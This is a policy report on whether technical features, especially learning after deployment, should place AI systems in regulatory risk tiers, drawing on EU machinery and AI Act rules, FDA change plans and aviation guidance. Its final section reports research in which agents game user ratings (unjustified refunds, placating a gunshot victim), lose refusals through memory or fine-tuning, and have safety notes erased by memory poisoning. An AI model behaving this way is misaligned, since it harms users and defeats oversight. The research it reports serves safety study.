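# Are architectural properties useful triggers for AI risk tiers?

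## Risk tiers, triggers and how to judge them

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort systems into risk tiers, categories that each carry a fixed set of duties, with the heaviest duties for the systems they consider most risky. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the Act bans some practices, treats systems in fields such as employment, law enforcement and judicial administration as high-risk, and places everything else in either a limited-risk tier with transparency duties or a minimal-risk tier. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment (a procedure to show that a product meets the legal requirements), arrange for human oversight and write extensive technical documentation.

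A trigger is the fact about a system, its use or its developer that places the system in a tier. In motorcycle licensing, engine size is a trigger. It is an imperfect guide to who will crash, but an official can check it before anyone rides.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines risk tiers as "categories based on expected harm" that specify in advance which precautions and responses each level of risk will bring. Expected harm combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In one of the memo's illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Setting the responses in advance forces a company to commit to them before it has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

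Inspectors cannot measure expected harm by examining a product. Regulating by dangerous capabilities would be more direct, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges, but developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. Some duties must begin earlier. Caputo and colleagues want protection against model theft to start when training does, so someone must assign a provisional tier before the system exists. A regulator therefore needs a proxy for expected harm that it can check early.

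Laws and proposals draw these stand-ins from four families:

- **Technical features** concern how a system is built or configured. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, singles out safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.
- **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP.
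- **Intended use** is the purpose that the provider declares. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses works on this basis, and under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027.
- **Measured capability** is what a model can do in tests. US Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), orders a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under a voluntary scheme.

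### Defining scope without the word "AI"

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives the fullest legal argument against writing rules that simply apply to "AI". The paper concerns material scope, the part of a law that defines what it covers. Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition from constitutional principles and good legislative practice in the EU and the US. The definition must not include cases that need no regulation or exclude cases that do. It must be precise and understandable. It should also be practicable, so that an official can apply it easily with the information usually available, and flexible enough to survive technical progress.

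Existing definitions of AI do badly by these standards. A definition that covers any machine able to achieve goals includes game-playing programs that need no regulator. It also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails to achieve its goals, even though it is exactly the kind of car a regulator should worry about. Definitions that refer to human intelligence replace one vague term with another. Courts regularly interpret vague words, but Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the definition to judges would only pass the problem to them.

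The alternative is to define a law's scope by the causes of the risks it is meant to reduce. Schuett sorts these causes into technical approaches ("how it is made"), applications ("what it is used for") and capabilities ("what it can do"). Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, is a technical approach with its own known hazards, such as a system finding loopholes in its reward. Facial recognition is an application. The ability to make decisions with legal effect is a capability, and it distinguishes a virtual assistant that can buy things from one that only remembers birthdays.

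Schuett then scores each category against the six requirements. Technical approaches do well on precision, understandability and practicability, but they cover both too much and too little. Many systems built with reinforcement learning are harmless, and no single technique accounts for all the risks that matter. Capabilities also fail on coverage, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. Only applications avoid covering too much, because the regulator often aims to reduce the risks of that specific application. They still cover too little, since two systems with the same application can carry different risks.

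Schuett proposes combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This reduces the number of harmless systems in scope, but each added condition also creates another way to avoid the rule. A police force whose face-matching system was trained by some other method would fall outside the sample rule. Schuett calls the scoring "necessarily subjective", and some of it is out of date. Schuett rates capabilities as precise because a system either can or cannot move objects, but skill at hacking or biology is a matter of degree.

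The law has since moved away from the technical part of this approach. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined a list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses, and Schuett regarded its definition of AI as an "empty shell" around those lists. In the final Act, the annex that once listed techniques lists product-safety laws instead. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system and says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system that never adapts can still qualify.

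### Models, systems and settings

Some facts that people describe as architectural are not facts about a model. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, arranged in a structure called its architecture. During training, a computer program runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step. The developer releases the model by letting others use it, either by running it on the developer's own servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The model is locked if its weights then stay the same until the developer issues an update.

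In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use "model" for the weights and source code, and "system" for everything around them, such as the customer interface and connections to other software. They add that there is no common agreement on the boundary between the two.

An operator, meaning whoever runs the model in a product, can change much of the system without changing the model's weights. For example, the operator can set the temperature. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the software always takes the most probable piece. The operator also controls which tools the model can use. Connecting it to a command line, for instance, can let a model that could otherwise only return text delete files. The operator can also decide how many steps the system may take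 before a person has to approve the next one.

A rule that depended on random outputs would therefore depend on one entry in a configuration file, which an operator could set to zero for an inspection and restore afterwards. Tool access matters far more to what a system can do, but it is just as easy to change, and a regulator that looks only at the model will miss it. Caputo and colleagues note that scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can push an already released system into a higher tier. The AI Act partly recognises this, since its criteria for judging whether a general-purpose model carries systemic risk (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) include the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The compute thresholds measure neither. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing regime based on such thresholds attaches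 its duties to training and none to inference, the running of a finished model.

### Four tests of a trigger

Schuett's requirements are for legal wording. Heim and Koessler say a regulatory metric should, among other things, track risk, be measurable early, be open to outside verification and be hard to circumvent. Four tests cover most of both sets of criteria and apply to any trigger.

**How well does the trigger predict harm?** According to a recital of the AI Act, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Most triggers are at least one step removed from harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that training compute is two steps removed, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

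**Can an outsider observe the trigger?** A company that rents out computer chips can verify how much computation a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. It is much harder for an outsider to see the settings inside a company's own product. The rule itself can also be hidden. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that Executive Order 14409 offers no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Developers may learn their own results, but nobody outside the process can check whether the threshold is sensible.

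A trigger can be accurate when a law passes and useless a few years later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computation spent on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, though they thought the change might be gradual. Schuett rates the flexibility of technical approaches as "unknown" because nobody can say whether today's methods will still be in use.

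**How hard is it to evade?** A trigger should be hard to evade without making the model less dangerous. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a trigger on this ground. With the architecture and training method held fixed, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model, so evading the trigger removes some of the risk. By contrast, setting the temperature to zero to evade a trigger takes almost no effort and doesn't remove the model's knowledge of, say, toxic chemistry.

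These criteria can conflict. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they prefer compute as a first filter because a regulator can measure it easily and before training starts.

### Flags, misses and redesigns

An invented example shows how the first and last tests interact. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are dangerous, and the regulator adopts some technical feature as its trigger. The feature flags 200 systems, and 40 of those are dangerous. The trigger catches 80% of the dangerous systems, but only 20% of the systems it flags are dangerous. The makers of the other 160 carry the extra duties even though their systems are harmless.

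Now suppose that the makers of 20 of the 40 dangerous systems redesign them so that they lose the feature and keep the danger.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Systems flagged | 200 | 180 |
| Dangerous systems flagged | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Share of dangerous systems caught | 80% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | about 11% |
| Share of unflagged systems that are dangerous | 1.25% | about 3.7% |

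Only 2% of the country's systems changed, but the trigger now catches half as many harmful systems, and the 160 harmless ones are still in the tier. A study done before the law took effect would have correctly reported the 80% figure, but that figure would have been a poor guide to what the law achieved.

If the redesign instead removes the danger along with the feature, the country has 20 fewer dangerous systems than before, and the trigger catches 20 of the 30 that remain, or 67%. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute amounts to a claim that evasion will mostly have this effect.

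Whether 20% is good enough depends on what happens after a system is flagged. If the company only has to notify the authorities and run some tests, 160 unnecessary notifications may be acceptable for the sake of 40 useful ones. If the flag stops a product from going on sale, the same error rate is hard to defend. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung apply this reasoning to compute thresholds, which they would not use to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A real regulator also doesn't know which systems are dangerous, so it must estimate both percentages from indirect evidence.

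### Unpredictable and dangerous

The case for technical features usually starts from unpredictability, which is a different property from danger. A system that learns in use, or chooses its outputs partly at random, may do something its makers did not foresee, but that alone does not make it dangerous. If a program writes bedtime stories by random sampling, it will produce a new one every night, and it is hard to see how it would injure anyone. A circular saw can take off a hand even though it does the same thing every time.

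The European Union's machinery regulation treats the seriousness of a risk separately from uncertainty about it. It measures seriousness by the probability and severity of harm. Categories of machinery that present a serious inherent risk go on one of two lists, Part A or Part B, which have different conformity assessment procedures. Circular saws and portable chainsaws are in Part B. To be in Part A, a category must also meet at least one further condition, such as uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment for new technologies. Uncertainty without serious risk does not put a machine on either list. A lack of technical standards or a record of repeated accidents can also meet the further condition, so a place in Part A does not prove that a machine is unpredictable. Part A includes vehicle servicing lifts as well as self-evolving safety components.

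Justifying a technical trigger therefore requires showing both that the feature makes behaviour harder to foresee and that the unforeseen behaviour is likely to hurt someone. The likelihood of harm depends heavily on what the system controls and who is near it. For example, a component that keeps learning might pick a bad song if it runs a music player, but it might fail to detect a hand if it controls the guard of a metal press.

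## Rules triggered by learning after deployment

The European Union's machinery regulation contains the clearest example of a technical feature that decides a product's tier. From 20 January 2027, an outside assessor must examine safety equipment that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". (Many summaries still give 14 January, the date in the regulation as first printed.) Most readers would take the phrase to mean equipment that keeps learning after its sale, but there is a dispute over whether it also covers equipment that stopped learning before its sale. If it does, the rule applies to most safety equipment that contains AI, rather than a handful of products.

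### Two categories of machinery

The phrase appears twice in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. The first entry covers safety components, which manufacturers sell separately. A safety component can be software alone, provided its purpose is to protect people and its failure would endanger them. The second entry covers machinery with a built-in self-evolving safety system that nobody has sold separately, and only that system needs the outside assessment.

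A camera unit that stops a metal press when it detects a hand, and that keeps learning on the factory floor, falls under the first entry. If the maker of the press developed the unit as part of the machine, it falls under the second instead. Software that learns when to order spare parts for the same press falls under neither because it does not protect anyone.

Most manufacturers of machinery assess their own products. Manufacturers of products in Part B may do so too, if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Manufacturers of products in Part A must involve a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a national government. They can choose to have it examine the design and a specimen of the product, verify each unit, or approve and supervise their whole quality system. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the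 Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that a notified body is obligatory for everything in Part A. They add that certificates issued under the old law stay valid until they expire, although a product may need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

Devices that detect people near a machine are already in Part B. One example is the light curtain, which stops a machine when something breaks a beam of light. Such a device moves to Part A if it has self-evolving machine learning, even though its job is the same. The technical feature therefore changes the tier, but only in combination with a safety function. Schuett recommended this kind of combined definition, which leaves out the many learning systems that could not injure anyone.

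### The Commission's reasons

The European Union's new machinery regulation has a list of high-risk machinery, as did the 2006 directive it replaces. According to a recital in the regulation, the old list was based on the hazards of a product's use or on its protective role, but newer designs might carry higher risks "regardless of such intended use". It lists four characteristics of self-evolving safety systems that could make harm more likely and more severe: dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity.

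The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) raised concerns that software updates could change how a machine behaves after its sale, and that manufacturers might not be able to assess the risks of machine learning fully before the product went on the market. This is a serious problem for product law of this type, which judges a machine at the moment of sale. If the machine later changes its own rules, the assessment no longer fully describes it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, mentions warehouse robots that follow a worker around and memorise routes and obstacles as they carry loads. A manufacturer can test such a robot thoroughly and still not know what it will have learned after a year in a customer's warehouse.

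Small Business Standards' *Regulation on machinery products* (2021), a set of slides on the proposal, concluded that a manufacturer cannot put a machine on the market at all if it cannot foresee the risks of the machine's evolving behaviour.

The Commission had little accident data to support this trigger. The impact assessment acknowledges that the EU does not track workplace accidents involving industrial robots. It also reports that most stakeholders thought the old directive accounted sufficiently for new technology, at least to a moderate extent, though some worried about AI and autonomous machines. One of the Commission's stated concerns was that accidents would undermine trust in the new technology. The trigger is thus a precaution against products that are hard to assess rather than a response to recorded injuries.

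Better data may come, but slowly. The Commission has hired a contractor to analyse accidents involving high-risk machinery, and national figures are inconsistent and lack detail, according to the expert group's minutes. Member states and industry both wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident. Without that information, nobody can say whether self-evolving components belong in Part A.

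### Can a locked model be self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The difficult case is a neural network that the manufacturer trains in its own laboratory, locks and then installs.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that a locked network's behaviour counts as evolving because it evolved during training. Intertek, a testing and certification company, calls this a "capability-based" interpretation. On this view, the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the network having learned at all. The article lists systems that would probably need the stricter treatment, including pre-trained classifiers, combinations of several trained models, and models that learned by reinforcement and were then frozen. It attributes the interpretation to research and expert opinion but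 doesn't name the research or the experts. The page also advertises Intertek's services for compliance with the machinery regulation and for AI assurance, so the company would gain customers if its reading prevailed. That is a reason to check the argument against the legal text, which the article hardly quotes.

On the narrow reading, only a system that can still change itself in use is self-evolving. The two readings give these results for a device that stops a press when it detects a hand:

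| Device | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain with a fixed program | Part B | Part B |
| Camera with a locked neural network | Part B | Part A |
| Camera with a locked network that the maker retrains and replaces every month | Part B | Part A |
| Camera with a network that learns on the factory floor | Part A | Part A |

Several parts of the regulation support the narrow reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to the adjacent words "using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise over the product's life from "an intended evolution" of its behaviour, and the rules on control systems refer to the machine's "learning phase". Both suggest changes after the sale. The drafting history also supports the narrow reading. In 2021 the Commission spoke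 of listing machinery with AI systems that fulfil a safety function as high-risk, but the final list uses the more restrictive phrase.

The regulation's reasons support the broad reading, because a locked network depends on data as much as one that is still learning and is just as opaque. The recital that was supposed to settle the scope excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A locked network arguably meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because nobody programmed its rules; the Commission's impact assessment describes machine-learning systems as "trained" rather than "programmed". Locked networks therefore fall somewhere between the software the recital includes and the software it excludes.

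A practical argument also favours the broad reading. Intertek points out that only a small share of deployed systems keep learning in use. The regulation makes such systems even harder to build for safety purposes, because it forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, where the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. Under the narrow reading, the new categories might therefore contain almost no products, which would be an odd result for a provision that took years to negotiate. Still, legislators sometimes write rules for products they expect to arrive later, and the wording fits the narrow reading better.

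Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells compliance software, reports that as of 11 November 2026 the Commission had published four chapters of its own guide, on cybersecurity, seating and restraint systems, vibration, and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. Even an agreed chapter would not be binding. When the expert group discussed a similar ambiguity about seat belts, member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. Manufacturers with a locked model in a safety component must therefore decide for themselves, weeks before the rule applies, whether to pay for an outside assessment that the law may not require.

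The choice of reading also affects how easily a manufacturer can avoid the trigger. Under the narrow reading, it can freeze the model, collect data from its customers' machines, retrain the model on its own premises and send out a new version every month. The equipment's behaviour still changes after the sale, but someone can test each version first, so this redesign also removes some of the risk, by an amount that depends on the testing. The manufacturer must include foreseen updates in its original risk assessment, but a planned update does not count as a "substantial modification" and so does not lead to a new conformity assessment.

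An inspector can find out whether a model has stayed locked. The regulation requires machinery to collect evidence of changes to its software, and a log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Learning in use is therefore easier to observe than most settings inside a company's product, which makes it a better trigger in that respect. The broad reading is also easy to check, since a manufacturer knows whether it used machine learning. Manufacturers would find it harder to avoid without giving up machine learning, but it would also send many locked and well-tested devices to an outside assessor.

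The regulation also addresses the hazard of learning directly, through requirements that apply whoever carries out the assessment. If a self-evolving machine is designed for some degree of autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space and allow it to be corrected at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the control system must also allow data on the software's safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

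### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

AI safety components in machinery were due to come under both the machinery regulation and the high-risk requirements of the European Union's AI Act. In July 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the overlap by moving machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and the substantive requirements for these products come through the law for their sector.

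The Commission must now add AI requirements to the safety annex of the machinery regulation. These additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show conformity by following the standards made for the AI Act.

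The Omnibus did not change the list in Annex I of the machinery regulation, so for about eighteen months after January 2027, a manufacturer may have to take a self-evolving component to a notified body before the detailed AI requirements are in force. The body will assess the component against the general safety rules and the control-system provisions described above.

The disputed phrase affects more than the choice of assessor. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, and one of its conditions is that the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, as everything in Part A does. A broad reading of "self-evolving" would therefore also make it easier to bring locked models under the requirements due in 2028.

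### More duties in the same tier under the AI Act

For systems outside machinery, the AI Act does not use learning to decide whether a system is high-risk. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), includes "adaptiveness" as an optional feature, which a recital explains as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, whether or not the program keeps learning after deployment. A music service does not become high-risk by adjusting to its listeners every day.

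Once a system is in the high-risk tier, learning after deployment triggers two special rules. Article 15(4) concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the data it learns from. If the ranking program places applicants from one university too low, employers who follow its advice will hire fewer of them. If the program then learns from the list of people hired, that list will seem to confirm that those applicants were weak, and the program will rank the next group from that university even lower. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must have measures to deal with any loops that remain. A locked program can be just as biased at release, but its bias will not grow this way unless someone retrains it.

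Article 43(4) deals with assessments going out of date when the product changes, a problem that also worried the Commission about machinery. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The assessor can then examine the limits within which the system will change. This works only if the provider can state those limits, which is easier for a program that adjusts a few thresholds than for one that could learn almost anything.

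The requirements that the Commission must reflect in the machinery regulation by 2028 include the feedback-loop rule but not Article 43(4). For planned changes, machinery manufacturers will have to rely on the machinery regulation's definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

### The FDA moves from locked algorithms to change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, at first distinguished sharply between software that learns in use and software that does not. Over the next five years it built a procedure in which the distinction matters much less.

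In a discussion paper of April 2019, the FDA called an algorithm locked if it gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The definition of "locked" combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. A language model that samples its answers at random can give different answers to the same input even if its weights never change. Combining the two properties caused little trouble in 2019, when the agency was thinking mainly of software that read scans or monitored patients.

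Until then, the FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms. Its existing rules required a new submission for many significant changes to a device, so a device that changed continually might always be under review. The paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in two documents, one setting out what they planned to change and the other how they would control the risks.

One of the paper's examples is intensive care software that analyses heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to produce fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained version meets the agreed conditions, the manufacturer can release it without another review. But if the manufacturer then discovers that the software can predict instability fifteen minutes ahead and wants to tell hospitals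 so, the FDA must review that claim because it is new and outside the plan.

In February 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides medical staff through taking ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications, though it did not yet have formal rules for such plans. In a January 2021 action plan, the agency promised guidance on them, by then calling them "predetermined change control plans". In December 2022 Congress wrote them into law in a new section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer no longer needs a new submission for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024.

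Under the final guidance a plan has three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The third is an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes. For the intensive care software, with figures invented for illustration, a plan might run as follows:

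1. The manufacturer may retrain the model on new patient recordings in order to reduce false alarms. It may make no other change under the plan.
2. It collects recordings from at least ten hospitals and sets aside those of 2,000 patients for testing. The model never trains on these.
3. It releases the new version only if that version detects at least 95% of emergencies overall and at least 93% in every age group, with fewer false alarms than before.
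4. It tells hospitals what has changed, watches the alarm rate after release and keeps the old version ready in case it has to go back.
5. The impact assessment considers what could go wrong, such as a version that produces fewer false alarms because it waits longer before sounding any alarm, and explains which test would detect this.

If the retrained version detects only 94% of emergencies, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, however much quieter it is.

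The guidance covers both manual updates by the manufacturer and automatic updates by the software. A company that retrains a locked model every year can therefore use the same procedure as one whose model adapts at each hospital. Neither choice changes the device's regulatory class, which depends mainly on its intended use and its risks. Automatic updates do make an acceptable plan harder to write, because the manufacturer must design tests that run without a person checking the results and must explain what happens if devices at different hospitals start to behave differently.

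A plan of this kind is also harder to evade than a trigger that depends on the word "learning". A manufacturer gains nothing by relabelling continuous learning as a series of monthly updates, because significant changes need an authorised plan or a new submission either way. But the plan depends on its tests, and if the 2,000 test patients don't resemble those in a rural hospital, a new version can meet every condition in the plan and still do worse there.

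### Aviation keeps learning out of the air

Aviation authorities have been more cautious. They certify a specific aircraft design, and later changes to it also need approval. A component that learned in flight would change the design without approval, and two initially identical aircraft would gradually become different.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) early guidance on machine learning covered only models trained offline and frozen at the time of approval. It excluded online learning, in which a model continues to change in operation. EASA sorts AI applications into levels by how they divide work and authority between people and machines. Under the guidance, learning in operation does not raise an application's level, but it leaves the applicant without an accepted method of showing that the system is safe. In practice, this is a greater obstacle than a higher level would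 be. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which opened for comment in November 2025, builds on the guidance and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly separates "learned" AI, which finishes learning before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps learning in operation. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats the two as different safety assurance problems. Engineers can test a learned system as a fixed version and treat a retrained one as a new version. For a learning system, they would also have to justify confidence in versions that do not exist yet.

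Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. These requirements include the rule on feedback loops, so the Commission must now consider a hazard of continued learning when it writes those aviation rules. EASA's early guidance offered no route to approval for systems that continue to learn.

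## Whether learning after deployment predicts failure

Regulators of machinery, medical devices and aircraft make learning systems harder to approve mainly because nobody can fully test a system that will change later. That is a reason to expect weak evidence about these systems, but it doesn't show that they cause more harm. Recent experiments show that AI agents can lose much of their safety training as they learn, although in some of the worst results the weights never changed. Models that stop learning before deployment also fail, because the people and places they are used with change.

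### How learning systems go wrong

A system's behavior can drift without anyone attacking it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that adjusts its weights to increase user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to give in more often, so the safety test it passed before release no longer reflects how it behaves.

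Users can also deliberately corrupt a system that learns after deployment by feeding it bad data, which is called poisoning. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. But Tay also repeated sentences on request, so some of its worst posts involved no learning, which makes the case weaker evidence that learning after deployment leads to failure.

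Attackers can also poison an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack that fills the memory with near-copies of a safety note. When the software cleans up the memory, it merges or deletes the original note, and later versions of the agent have no record of the restriction.

The AI Act addresses feedback loops because they can reinforce bias, but they can also hide a danger. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient is about to develop a severe infection. Doctors treat the patient early, the infection never develops, and the hospital records a healthy outcome. A model that learns from those records may then treat the warning signs as harmless. Another loop arises when a language model is trained on text from earlier versions. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that repeating this training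 made models lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and eventually produce nonsense. Either loop can also arise when a developer retrains a locked model.

Finally, neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new. The Oxford article points out that this can include a model's safety training, which sits in the same weights as everything else. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents got worse at earlier tasks whether they updated their weights, their memory, their stored skills or the order in which they worked.

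### Experiments on agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean that an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended harm.

One experiment changed only an agent's memory and left its weights the same. The researchers built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and gave it three rounds of practice on a standard set of software repairs. The agent saved summaries of the strategies that had worked. Before the practice, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, and 0.6% of the requests succeeded. With access to the summaries, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor did what the request asked.

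In a second memory experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings at the expense of the user's interests in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the history. But the researchers had written the histories to encourage the bad choice, so 60% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

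A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service came closer to ordinary use. The agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. Then it gave a customer an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The decline was sudden, but its exact shape is uncertain because the researchers tested the agent with only ten questions at each stage.

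Safety declined more slowly when the weights changed. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves by inventing coding problems and solving them. All of these models became less safe, even when their self-made training data contained nothing harmful, and measurements at every tenth step of one such run showed a gradual decline. An inspector testing such a model monthly would have a fair chance of noticing this, but could easily miss the start of the refund problem.

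Two other experiments provide less evidence about learning in use. In one, software rearranged a coding agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its results, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement, which produced three answers and chose one, looked harmless, but the selection step could choose a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. A developer could do this kind of optimisation before release, lock the result and sell a product with the same fault. In the other experiment, agents wrote small software tools and reused them later, with unsafe results in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. That figure doesn't show how often the same agents would have written unsafe code from scratch.

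Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

### Repeated training and safeguards

A model's safety training can weaken when a developer adapts the model several times. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two small language models on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 ordinary examples for each subject. They measured safety on a 100-point scale that combined refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. After the three rounds, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 and Mistral-7B's from 88.7 to 39.2.

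Llama's average score on the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7 over the same period, so a company that measured only usefulness would have seen an improvement. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), harmless training data can weaken safeguards because the damage comes from the adjustments to the model, not necessarily from the content of the examples.

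The loss can be avoided. Guo and colleagues devised a method that estimates which directions of change would damage the model's safety behaviour, steers training away from them and tests the model after each subject. It kept the safety scores at 85.2 and 82.6, and Llama's subject score was only about a point lower than with ordinary training. Both models date from 2023 and are far smaller than today's leading models, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen to those.

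These experiments also make it harder to say which models count as "locked". Guo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable layers on top. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the added layers to a sticky note in a cookbook. A supplier could truthfully say that its base model had not changed even if the safety score of the whole model had halved. The researchers also did all the training offline, so each resulting model would be locked if someone sold it. The experiments therefore measure the effect of repeated training, regardless of when it happens.

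How much goes wrong also depends heavily on whether updates are vetted. *DoppelVet* (2026) tested agents over ten rounds of self-updating. Without vetting, they adopted a harmful update in 47.41% of runs. When a separate procedure vetted each update first, that fell to 0.86%, and the agents still kept about 90% of their opportunities for safe updates. The result comes from the procedure's own developers and from laboratory tasks. Still, the agents were learning in both conditions, so a trigger that records only whether a system learns would put them in the same tier, even though their rates of harmful updates differed by a factor of about 55.

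### Do leading models learn in use?

At the start of 2026, general-purpose AI models did not learn after deployment, at least in the sense of changing their weights. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) stated that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The Oxford article (January 2026) likewise described the weights of models such as Claude as fixed while people use them, with new versions released in separate, controlled steps.

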